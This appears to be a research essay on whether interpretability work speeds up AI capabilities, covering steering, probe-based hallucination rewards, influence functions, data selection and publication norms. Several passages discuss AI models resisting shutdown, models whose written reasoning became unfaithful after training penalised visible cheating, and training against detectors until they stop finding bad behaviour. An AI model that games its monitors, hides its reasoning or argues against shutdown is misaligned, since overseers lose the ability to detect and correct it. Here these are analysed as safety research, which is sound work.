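A company's silence about steering is weak evidence that the company doesn't use the technique, because steering is easy to hide. Developers can store a constant steering vector in a model's parameters as a bias term, which adds no computation when the model runs. Li and colleagues published a version of Llama 2 modified in this way. A customer using such a model through a company's servers could not tell that it was steered.

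The experiments are a better reason to doubt that companies gain much from steering. Developers can already use the two main alternatives, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting takes as little compute as steering and beat it on AxBench and TruthfulQA, while fine-tuning can teach a model skills it lacks. Steering is most attractive to people who have the model's parameters but little compute or data, which describes academics and hobbyists better than Anthropic or OpenAI. It also suits people who want to switch a behaviour on and off during an experiment, which is mostly something researchers need for testing.

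## Interpretability used as a training signal

Some researchers now use what they find inside a model to decide what training teaches it, whereas steering changes how a finished model behaves while it runs. If training this way works well, understanding models leads very directly to improving them, because the findings become part of the training process.

### Intentional design

Goodfire, founded to develop and sell interpretability, calls its version of the idea intentional design. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* mentioned the approach in July 2025 as a way to fix faults found through interpretability. In February 2026 the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out a full research programme in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He describes ordinary training as expensive guesswork, in which developers choose data, train and test a model, and change the data if they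 dislike the result. He wants developers to see what a model would learn from each example and let it learn only part of that.

The essay's example is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire compares the gradient from such a text with the directions found by a sparse autoencoder to see how strongly the text would push the model towards each labelled concept. Another language model could then read the labels and decide to keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate talk.

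Deleting the unwanted part of the gradient fails because the model still learns the unwanted behaviour in another way. McGrath calls this approach fighting gradient descent, and instead looks for methods that make the desired behaviour the easiest to learn.

McGrath's stated purpose is alignment, which means giving AI systems the values and goals people intend. But in the essay, McGrath also promises more efficient training and a "dramatically better return to scale". The programme therefore aims partly to improve capabilities, unlike most of the safety research covered so far.

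### Rewards from a probe

The programme's first demonstration dealt with hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. But checking a claim about someone's life takes a person or a strong model with web search, and both are too slow and expensive to use millions of times. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict such a grader's verdict from a model's activations.

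They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model trained to follow instructions. The model answered questions from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in the answers and used web search to label each one as supported or false. With these labels, Goodfire trained the probes for a four-step process:

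1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
2. When that probability is high, the model receives a separate prompt asking it to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. It writes several possible responses.
3. A third probe scores the withdrawals and a fourth scores the corrections. Both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which training does not change.
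4. Reinforcement learning then uses the probe's score, multiplied by scores for readability and relevance, as the reward.

In one answer the model wrote that Babe Ruth had won 12 World Series titles, then corrected itself and gave the right number, seven.

After training, the same probes can also monitor the model as it answers a user, and the system inserts corrections mid-answer. The system can generate 32 possible responses to each suspect claim and use the probes to choose the best one.

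### What remains without the probes

Prasad and colleagues report that their model hallucinated 58% less than the original, but only with the probes running and 32 attempts at each correction. The table compares this result with those from simpler set-ups.

| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model with probes and inserted corrections | About 31% |
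| Trained model with probes, corrections kept out of the text | 31% |
| Trained model with probes, inserted corrections and 32 attempts | 58% |

A developer who released the trained model without the probes would lose most of the benefit. More than half of that benefit is available without reinforcement learning.

Of the 58 percentage points, 10 come from the change in the model itself and 13 from repairing individual claims. The other 35 come from the effect of inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. After correcting an early mistake, the model no longer bases further claims on it and may also become more careful. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model did not resolve 42% of those it was asked about.

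A model can make fewer false claims by saying less, so Prasad and colleagues counted the claims in each answer. The trained model averaged 63.4, compared with 63.6 for the original. With inserted corrections, the average fell to 59.1, a 7% drop that is far too small to explain the result.

Scores on ten standard benchmarks were mostly within a point of the original model's. The exception was MMLU, which fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce on a test of about 14,000 questions. The checks on mathematics are weak because the original model scored only 23% on the MATH benchmark in this set-up, compared with 84% in Google's report. Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final results, so any consistent mistakes would affect both, though the team checked many of its verdicts by hand.

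The clearest advantage is cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,818. Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, or 90 times as much. The comparison excludes the one-off cost of labelling data for the probes.

The probes also did better than prompting Gemma to grade its own corrections. When each method chose among 256 attempts, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about truth that is missing from its grades. Goodfire's summary, *Features as Rewards*, suggests some reasons. A model must be able to make things up to write fiction, and ordinary post-training may reward confident answers whether or not they are true.

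### A gain in safety or in capabilities

Reducing hallucinations improves both safety and capabilities. People can come to harm by relying on false medical or legal claims, and a model that admits its mistakes is easier to oversee. Customers also pay for accuracy, and one false claim can make an AI agent fail at a long task. If a task depends on 20 independent claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, all 20 are true 36% of the time. Cutting the error rate by 58% raises this to 65%, while cutting it by 10% raises it only to 40%.

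However, the trained model does not reason better than the original, and the method did not reduce the compute needed to reach any general level of performance. It could have a larger effect on capabilities only if it were used on other tasks that a program cannot check. Prasad and colleagues suggest using it to reduce flattery, or to shorten a model's code or reasoning without making it worse, which would directly save compute. Someone must still grade enough examples to train the probe. After that, applying the grader's judgement takes far fewer resources, which matters most where the resources needed for grading limit training.

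### Influence functions

Feature rewards affect how a model learns from its own answers. Data attribution can help developers choose which text to train on by estimating how much each training example contributed to something a model does.

A common tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. Let f be a quantity of interest, such as the probability that a model gives a certain answer. The influence of a training example z on f is

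influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the example z, and ∇f(θ) shows how f changes as the parameters move. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. An extra example moves the parameters further in directions where the loss on the other data rises slowly. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives the approximate change in f from adding z once.

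A simple model shows that this works. Suppose its only parameter is a number θ, which it predicts every time. It learns from 100 numbers by minimising half the squared error, so the best θ is their average, say 50, and H is 1. For a new number, 70, the gradient is 50 − 70 = −20. If f is θ, the influence is 20, so the formula predicts that adding 70 to the training data will raise the average by 20/100 = 0.2. The true rise is 20/101, or about 0.198.

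For a language model, H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so it is too large to calculate exactly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of H from much smaller matrices. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods and about as accurate. The Anthropic team studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model previously studied with influence functions had 300 million.

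Grosse and colleagues were explicitly motivated by safety. They wanted to know, for example, whether a model's request not to be shut down repeats passages from its training data or comes from something more sophisticated. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts only shared words with its answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. The theme of survival had apparently influenced the larger model's answer. The team concluded that such role-playing comes from imitation, not sophisticated planning.

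"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" also warns that influence functions are a poor match for the real effect of retraining a neural network, and that the search covered only part of the training data. The approximation it used grew out of work on capabilities, since James Martens and Roger Grosse published its predecessor in 2015 as a way to train networks faster.

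### Choosing training data by influence

A developer can also use influence scores to rank candidate training examples by how much they would help. *ZOIF* (2026) describes influence functions as a prominent tool for this. According to *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), the first method to use them in post-training language models was LESS, which Mengzhou Xia and colleagues published in 2024. LESS picks examples whose gradients resemble those from a few examples of the target task. Xia and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on the 5% of the data that LESS chose often worked better than fine-tuning on all of it.

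*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang et al., 2026) selects pretraining text at every training step by estimating how much a step on each candidate text would reduce the loss on a target set. It replaces H⁻¹ with the rescaling that the optimiser already applies to the gradient, which takes much less compute to calculate. It keeps the selection varied by penalising similar texts and adding some randomness.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, OPUS raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks by 2.2% over random selection. It matched random selection's performance with an eighth of the computation, and the selection added only 4.7% to the compute. Wang and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on scientific text. The model did better with 0.5 billion tokens chosen by OPUS than with 3 billion unselected ones.

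An eightfold gain equals about 14 months of progress at the sixfold yearly rate, but a leading developer would probably gain far less. Leading developers already filter their data, so random selection is a weak comparison, although adding OPUS to existing filters also helped. The test models were small. Wang and colleagues also built the target set from pretraining documents that resembled the benchmarks' questions, so some of the gain may be specific to those tests. Members of Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the research, so at least one major developer knows the method well, but it is unclear whether any released model was trained with it.

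*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) also notes that calculating influence has taken too much compute for wide use at scale, and that relying on it too heavily can make the data less diverse. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report mixed results so far. A text that once taught a model a skill may be useless after the model has learned it, so they consider past influence an unreliable guide to what to train on next. They argue that developers should use attribution to find general properties of useful text, which they can apply again without recalculating influence. They say their position fails if such rules can't beat filters that need little compute when both approaches use the same total compute, including the compute used to find the rules.

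Matlin and colleagues have ties to AI safety through MATS and the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, but they say they want attribution to guide pretraining. Their main worked example is a safety application, in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a small model. Removing the worst 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Discouraging the model from learning specific short passages reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10, in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

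Two papers provide direct evidence that researchers have reused Anthropic's tool to improve training. *TiKMiX* (2025), which adjusts the mixture of pretraining data, credits Grosse and colleagues with making influence functions practical for large language models. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) uses their method of calculating influence to choose examples for teaching a model to reason.

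However, the Anthropic paper probably sped up data selection very little. LESS and OPUS avoid the compute-heavy part of the formula that EK-FAC approximates, and both build on work that goes back to Koh and Liang. By 2020, researchers were already using simpler gradient comparisons to trace the effect of training examples. Without Anthropic's paper, influence-based selection would most likely have arrived at about the same time, though with fewer experiments using the full formula.

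### Predicting what data will teach

In June 2026, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* combined interpretability with data selection for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Before training, Goodfire runs the pairs through the model and looks at which internal concepts separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. This predicted which behaviours training would strengthen or weaken, and the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation (R² of 0.9).

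Goodfire tested the method on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from the non-profit institute Ai2. Training on Dolci made models better in general but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. Ai2 (2026) confirms that Goodfire traced part of this problem to individual pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. After Goodfire changed the data or the training, the models improved by a similar amount without becoming less safe. Goodfire only partly fixed another fault, in which models learned to invent web links.

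This work improves safety, but it also removes a reason to hold back training that raises performance, because developers no longer have to choose between better benchmark scores and a safer model. Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a product for companies that train models.

### The dispute over training on internals

Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent test. A developer would train a model without using interpretability, then examine its internals for deception or hidden goals. The test is much less informative if training has rewarded the model for passing it.

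The February 2026 forum discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* states the worry as a general rule that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Critics call such training "the most forbidden technique", a phrase used by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. They cite OpenAI's experience that penalising signs of cheating in models' written reasoning eventually made the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the models were doing. On this view, a developer could train a model until a detector no longer finds bad behaviour, and then be unable to confirm that the behaviour is gone because no detector is left that wasn't used in training.

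Some critics object mainly to selling the method. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in early 2026, and these critics doubt it can justify that valuation without eventually helping leading developers train their models or being bought by one. They also expect AI companies to use any technique that seems to work until someone proves it harmful, and think companies should instead have to show that a technique is safe before using it.

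Goodfire's founders accept much of the concern about safety. McGrath proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different, slower and more thorough set for testing, but concedes that tools that share assumptions may fail together. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview from March 2026, McGrath said nobody should use these methods on a frontier training run at the current level of understanding. McGrath would first want evidence that auditors could still find problems in a model at least as well as before. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, would not recommend using the methods to make a model less deceptive, and prefers low-stakes problems with measurable results, such as hallucinations. The founders are also withholding some results for safety and commercial reasons.

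They have been less definite about customers. Balsam described contracts starting at seven figures with organisations in fields such as life sciences, finance and government. McGrath has argued elsewhere that leading AI companies would be poor customers, because there are few of them and they could build the methods themselves, but has not ruled out selling to them. Possible products include monitoring tools and alignment techniques that bring a small, limited gain in capabilities. McGrath gave reducing hallucinations as an example of such a technique.

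Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defends research on using interpretability in training, pointing out that several safety groups already do it and that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what people want. Developers accept this for a model's outputs, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to treat internals differently before anyone has measured the effects. Nanda also argues that interpretability includes many techniques, so damage to one probe need not spread to the rest, and that interpretability's value as an independent test is unproven. Nanda worries more about repeatedly retraining the probe during training than about using a fixed one.

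Experiments so far support Goodfire on a narrow point. Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, studied the question more broadly and found that the result depends on the set-up, and that some versions fail. Hallucinations are also an unusually favourable case, because a grader with web search can check the facts without relying on the probe. Nobody has an equally good check for deception, so Goodfire's success is weak evidence about the uses that worry critics most.

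Nanda also thinks leading developers are unlikely to adopt such methods soon, because their training systems are highly optimised and difficult to change. This argument is weaker for feature rewards than for methods that alter the gradient. One critic estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days, and Nanda agreed that this version would be easier. Developers have also long used reward models, which are often ordinary language models with a simple probe-like layer at the end. The modest benefit is a better reason to expect slow adoption. A developer would be complicating a very expensive training run, and in the one published demonstration, the trained model on its own hallucinated only 10% less.

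## Evidence from citations, surveys and efficiency accounting

Induction heads, μP and attention sinks come up in debates about capability externalities because people have linked each to a better or cheaper model. Probably many more interpretability papers had no such effect, but few people write about them. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 477 papers on interpretability and analysis at just two conferences between 2018 and 2023. The famous examples show that such research sometimes helps developers, but not how often.

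Knowing how often safety papers speed up capabilities would not be enough either, because a few papers may produce most of the effect. Suppose 499 papers out of 500 change nothing and one cuts training compute by a third. The typical paper then has no effect, but the field as a whole has made training 1.5 times as compute-efficient. Some cases also go unseen because companies keep their designs secret. To get around these problems, researchers have counted citations across a whole field, surveyed the people in it, and divided a decade of efficiency gains among the methods that produced them.

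### Close to zero, or one tree of discoveries

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, which suggested that people instead try to work out how modern AI systems function. One reader replied that the two activities can't be separated, because a good interpretability tool is also a debugging tool. Graphics programmers can inspect each stage of what their software does, and this reader expected AI to progress much faster if engineers could do the same with neural networks. Another commenter asked for an example of a major advance that interpretability research had decisively influenced, and wrote that so far it had produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities."

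Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and posts as Dan H, has made the same case elsewhere, writing that "so far, transparency [interpretability] hasn't affected general capabilities." He wants to settle such questions by measurement. If a line of work improves some aspect of safety without making models better at coding or other general skills, that is evidence that it favours safety. The 2023 commenter proposed the same kind of test and gave the detection of trojans, harmful behaviours planted in a model, as an example of a safety measure.

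This test suits a method applied to a model, such as steering, but is of very little use for assessing a discovery. Olsson and colleagues did not improve any model when they described induction heads, so a comparison before and after their paper would have shown no effect on capabilities, even though Fu and colleagues soon used the finding to design H3.

Someone answered the 2023 challenge with Hyena, whose designers had cited a good deal of interpretability research, including Anthropic's work on induction heads. But no leading developer is known to have adopted Hyena, so it wasn't the state-of-the-art advance the commenter had asked for. The hybrid models of 2025 and 2026 are a better answer, since some of the best open-weight models use this design. But interpretability research is linked to them only through many other papers, so "decisively influenced" is still too strong.

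The opposing view is that understanding neural networks, aligning them and improving them all draw on the same body of discoveries. One researcher who holds this view compares it to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. The researcher accepts that interpretability has had almost no effect on capabilities so far, but attributes this to interpretability not being good yet. On this view, a really good tool would let someone see how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, chooses its moves, and then write the same algorithm by hand without a neural network. That person would also know a lot about how to build stronger systems. The researcher also thinks that pointing a powerful system at a chosen goal is harder than building it, so anyone who learns how to point one will learn most of how to build one along the way.

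Defenders of interpretability reply that making training more efficient is hard and many people are trying, so someone who isn't trying is unlikely to do it by accident. Critics point out that the physicists who discovered nuclear fission weren't trying to build a weapon. The fission example shows that such an accident can have enormous consequences, but it doesn't address the defenders' claim that one is unlikely.

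Both views fit the small effects seen so far. They disagree about whether the effects will grow as interpretability improves, as the one-tree view predicts. That prediction is hard to refute because its supporters can blame any disappointing result on interpretability not being good enough yet. So DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes fits both views.

A fair test would need a measure of interpretability that doesn't depend on capabilities. For example, researchers could replace part of a network with their explanation of that part and see how much of the network's performance remains. The one-tree view would be hard to defend if this measure improved greatly over several years and developers still found nothing to use, or if somebody built a reliable detector of deception from an understanding of models that didn't help in training them. If designers came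 to rely increasingly on reverse-engineered mechanisms as the explanations improved, "pretty much zero" would be out of date.

Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a capability externality. Hendrycks looks for effects on general abilities, while others count anything that makes AI products more valuable. Under the broader definition, Goodfire's work on hallucinations has a capability externality even though it doesn't improve the model's reasoning. Nearly any safety method that works on a commercial product would have one too.

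People also disagree about what interpretability includes. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that the study of attention, including attention sinks and unusually large activations, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Potts counts this work as interpretability, though much of it was informal and relied on intuition. Under his definition, the claim of zero externalities is plainly false, since OpenAI built a learned sink into gpt-oss. But the engineers who studied sinks were mostly not doing safety research, so the claim could still be nearly true of interpretability done for safety.

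Potts also wants interpretability researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. If many researchers do this, the field's future effects on capabilities will partly reflect their choice of goals, so those effects will be weaker evidence that understanding models inevitably advances capabilities as a by-product.

### How other researchers cite interpretability

Mosbach and colleagues examined the complaint that research on interpretability and analysis has little influence on how people build language models. They collected every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on natural language processing, and added the papers that cited them or were cited by them. The resulting network contained 185,384 papers. For papers from outside the two conferences, a classifier assigned a research area based on the title and abstract. It was right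 about 78% of the time on one test set and 88% on another, so the counts by research area are approximate.

Raw citation totals can mislead because a few famous papers attract most citations. Mosbach and colleagues therefore calculated how often a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper from another area in the same year. For 2023, the interpretability paper had more citations than a machine translation paper 57.1% of the time. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability papers by this measure that year.

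Most citations of interpretability research came from outside the field. Researchers working on efficient methods, machine learning and large language models cited it more often than others did, and one would expect a side effect on capabilities to appear in these areas. However, researchers cited the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, whereas they cited the most popular papers from other areas mainly because they were using the methods, which included widely used models and datasets.

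To look for deeper influence, Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers that the search engine Semantic Scholar labeled as drawing heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over 33% of the papers from outside interpretability proposed new methods. For instance, after reading an analysis of how worked examples in a prompt help a model, some researchers developed new ways to choose those examples.

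That figure is the share of papers heavily influenced by interpretability that propose a method. Mosbach and colleagues did not estimate the share of all new methods that interpretability influenced. The figure would be the same if interpretability had heavily influenced only a hundred papers ever and 33 of them proposed methods.

More direct evidence comes from Mosbach and colleagues' check of the 50 most-cited papers from other areas, 22 of which drew heavily on at least one interpretability paper. They concluded that the most influential work outside interpretability acknowledges the field's findings but is probably not driven by them. The count of 22 may overstate the influence, because software labeled which papers drew heavily on others, and a paper can rely heavily on another for evaluation without owing its main idea to it.

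The results are only loosely connected to safety research. Mosbach and colleagues included any work aimed at a deeper understanding of language systems, including tests of a model's limits and datasets that measure stereotypes. Evaluation was a main contribution of 32% of the 50 most-cited papers. Much of this work does not look inside a model, and most of the researchers who did it had no stated interest in the risks of advanced AI. Much of what safety researchers read is also published outside the two conferences. Mosbach and colleagues note that a lot of mechanistic interpretability appears in blog posts from Anthropic and on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, while other papers go to general machine learning conferences.

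Citations would be an unreliable guide to influence even with perfect coverage. Designers can use an idea without citing its source, especially once the idea is common knowledge, as may have happened with recall in the Qwen team's first hybrid model. They can also cite a paper that made no difference to their work, as Qiu and colleagues probably did with the paper on induction heads.

### What researchers say they use

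Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Only nine said interpretability had no effect on their work. The table shows the most common effects.

| Effect of interpretability research | Respondents who work on it | Respondents who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
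| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

The typical respondent from outside the field used its concepts "sometimes" in everyday work. Half of all respondents named better model capabilities as one reason the research is important, but more named understanding models' abilities and limits (90%) or explaining models to users (66%).

The answers about particular subjects are more useful here. For work on bias, 72% of respondents called interpretability very important, and for work on reasoning, 63% did. For the engineering of large language models, 47% called it somewhat important and 31% said it was not important, so at most 22% could have called it very important. Respondents saw the least benefit in engineering, which is the area closest to training a stronger model. This fits the papers that Mosbach and colleagues read, where new architectures and pretraining methods appeared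 less often than work on bias and reasoning.

Most survey respondents agreed that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower, but not impossible, without findings from interpretability and analysis research. People who worked on interpretability or read a lot of it gave it less credit than other respondents did. Their scepticism is more credible because they have an obvious motive to say the opposite. But Mosbach and colleagues point out that specialists may be judging the average paper, while outsiders read mostly the famous ones.

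"Slower" could mean a week or two years, and the survey deliberately left "progress" undefined. A respondent who values fairer or better-understood models might agree without believing that models became more capable. The sample was also poorly suited to learning about leading developers. PhD students made up 41.3% of it, and it included five full professors and one industry practitioner who was not a researcher. People who like interpretability were probably more willing to fill in a survey about it.

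Influence through teaching is even harder to measure. In one forum debate, a critic argued that courses use explanations of neural networks by Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, so widely that the explanations must make people better engineers. A defender thought that teachers chose them because they are interesting and clear, and that good engineers learn more from advice on debugging and software libraries. The two discussed betting on whether any of Olah's interpretability work would make the top ten in a survey of engineers' reading recommendations. Such a survey would reach the right people, but even a popular article may add little to what its readers would have learned elsewhere.

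### Dividing up a decade of efficiency gains

Another approach starts with the improvement in AI and traces its causes. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which changes in model design and training could account for that gain.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. On small transformers, they changed the activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer), the way the model represents position, the normalisation, the learning rate schedule and the optimiser, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. At this small scale, all the improvements they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers,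 together reduced it by less than 10×.

They took estimates for three more improvements from other research: 2× for mixtures of experts, about 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens, and about 3× for better data. Multiplying these by the 7.9× they had measured gives 75.8×, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the missing gain comes from improvements whose value grows with compute. Their main example is the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. A modern transformer's advantage over one without the post-2017 improvements stayed about the same as compute increased. They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and added the saving from the corrected scaling law.

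The total gain was about 3,360×. Because the separate gains multiply, their logarithms add up, so each gain's share of the total is its logarithm divided by ln 3,360. The corrected scaling law gave a 3.7× gain, so its share is ln 3.7 / ln 3,360 = 1.31 / 8.12, or about 16%.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
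| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other improvements, including mixtures of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

Ho and colleagues' estimate is still 6.5 times larger than this total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements may explain the difference, or that their trends may be slightly off. The trends are a serious weakness because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, which at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The 2023 compute figure is more than 100,000 times higher, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the 352× figure. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap between them and the transformers.

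If the broad result is right, one new architecture and one corrected formula account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Much of the apparently steady supply of new ideas would then be two ideas that became more valuable as companies spent more on compute, which leaves less for any other research to have contributed. The largest share, which comes from the transformer, also has little to do with interpretability or safety. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in 2014 to improve machine translation, and Google researchers designed the transformer in 2017 with translation as its main test.

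The 16% comes from understanding-oriented research, but it depends on the amount of compute and falls to zero at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the two scaling rules are equally good. Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms have given a total gain of perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in hardware over ten years. People who train small models have therefore gained much less from the past decade of research than OpenAI or Google have.

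The share also depends on the starting point. Starting from the early transformer instead of the LSTM removes the 352× factor and leaves a gain of 3.7 × 2.6, or 9.6×. The corrected scaling law then accounts for ln 3.7 / ln 9.6, or about 58%.

Growth rates also depend on the model used for comparison. As companies train larger mixture-of-experts transformers each year, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Relative to an ordinary transformer, their advantage stays at about 2×, so the growth rate is zero. Saying that scaling research caused a certain percentage of AI progress therefore makes little sense without giving the scale and the starting point. The 3.7× is also not a net contribution from this research, since part of it came from undoing the bad advice of 2020.

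No finding from interpretability appears among the components that Gundlach and colleagues examined. This is some evidence against a large effect on pretraining before 2024, but only weak evidence against smaller or later effects, partly because they listed designs and not the ideas behind them. A normalisation method has the same measured gain whether its inventor understood why it worked or found it by trying 50 alternatives. Their list also stops at innovations from 2023, the year after Anthropic published its paper on induction heads, so it leaves out Gated DeltaNet, Muon and the Qwen team's gated attention.

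Their method would also have missed some contributions from before 2024. They tuned the learning rate for each family of models and fitted a curve to predict it at other sizes. This is good practice, but it removes the benefit of μP, which gives developers good settings without that search. They also counted only pretraining compute, so a method that makes training more stable, speeds up a finished model or helps with reinforcement learning would contribute little or nothing to the total.

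This accounting is too coarse to show small gains in any case. Moonshot's hybrid design trained about 1.16 times as efficiently as full attention. If it had been included, it would have made up less than 2% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The unexplained factor of 6.5 could consist of about a dozen gains of that size.

### Interpretability that costs compute

Specialists still treat better training as a future goal for interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists more efficient training and inference among the field's possible applications. Its co-authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities and safety organisations, so people inside the leading companies share this hope. This fits the one-tree view, in which gains arrive after the science matures, but researchers can also list an application for years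 without delivering it.

Some interpretability research makes models much less efficient. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers trained with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which makes its computations easier to trace. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The part of the network responsible for tasks like this was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with a similar loss.

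These models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. At the sixfold yearly rate, that is equivalent to losing 31 to 46 months of progress. Part of the inefficiency arises because AI chips multiply full matrices very quickly but gain little speed when most of the entries are zero. No developer would build a commercial model this way if it took that much extra compute. The project therefore had no direct effect on capabilities, or a slightly negative one if it used staff and chips that OpenAI would otherwise have used for stronger models.

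The same may be true of interpretability more generally. The skills it requires overlap with those needed to improve AI, so some of the academics and students it attracts would otherwise have worked on capabilities. None of the citation counts, surveys or efficiency estimates includes this effect, which would slow capabilities. Its size depends on what these people would have done instead and on how many later use what they learned to build stronger models.

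The sparse models count against a simple version of the one-tree view, in which anything that makes a network easier to understand also makes it better. They don't refute the more careful version, because although Gao and colleagues made their models readable by restricting them, a mechanism discovered in a restricted model could still give someone an idea for an efficient one. Olsson and colleagues also explained induction heads most fully in small models that nobody would use as a product.

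## Whether and how to publish such research

A researcher with a new result has to decide whether to publish it before anyone knows how other people will use it. In April 2023 the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed this decision for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. They thought no general rule would work, because the decision depends mostly on how much a result helps alignment relative to capabilities. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing riskier results only to a few trusted people at first.

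Their reasons to publish would apply in most sciences. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and they can't build on work they haven't seen. Papers help newcomers enter the field and researchers find jobs and grants. Academics who see the work at conferences may join in. Researchers also check their results more carefully when others will read them.

The main risk is that understanding a system makes it easier to improve. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. But they had found two capability papers that drew on induction heads, and the designers confirmed that research on these heads was a core motivation. They thought that good tools could speed up debugging. They worried less about hype or future AI systems reading how people test them.

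Researchers can't take back a published result, and most readers of a popular machine learning paper care more about capabilities than about alignment. The effects also vary widely from one result to another, so publishing five minor results without harm teaches a researcher little about what a major one would do. Hobbhahn and Chan expected the tools most useful for alignment to be the most useful for capabilities too, so deciding whether to publish may get harder as the field improves.

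### The case for restraint

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. Soares asks researchers to keep private any understanding that could significantly advance the most capable models. They could still share it in a cross-organisation network whose members promise not to use it to advance capabilities.

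The proposal is mostly about the future. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But Soares expected that a field successful enough to matter would come across serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and would have to go private before then. Soares also thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with the capability research that people already publish.

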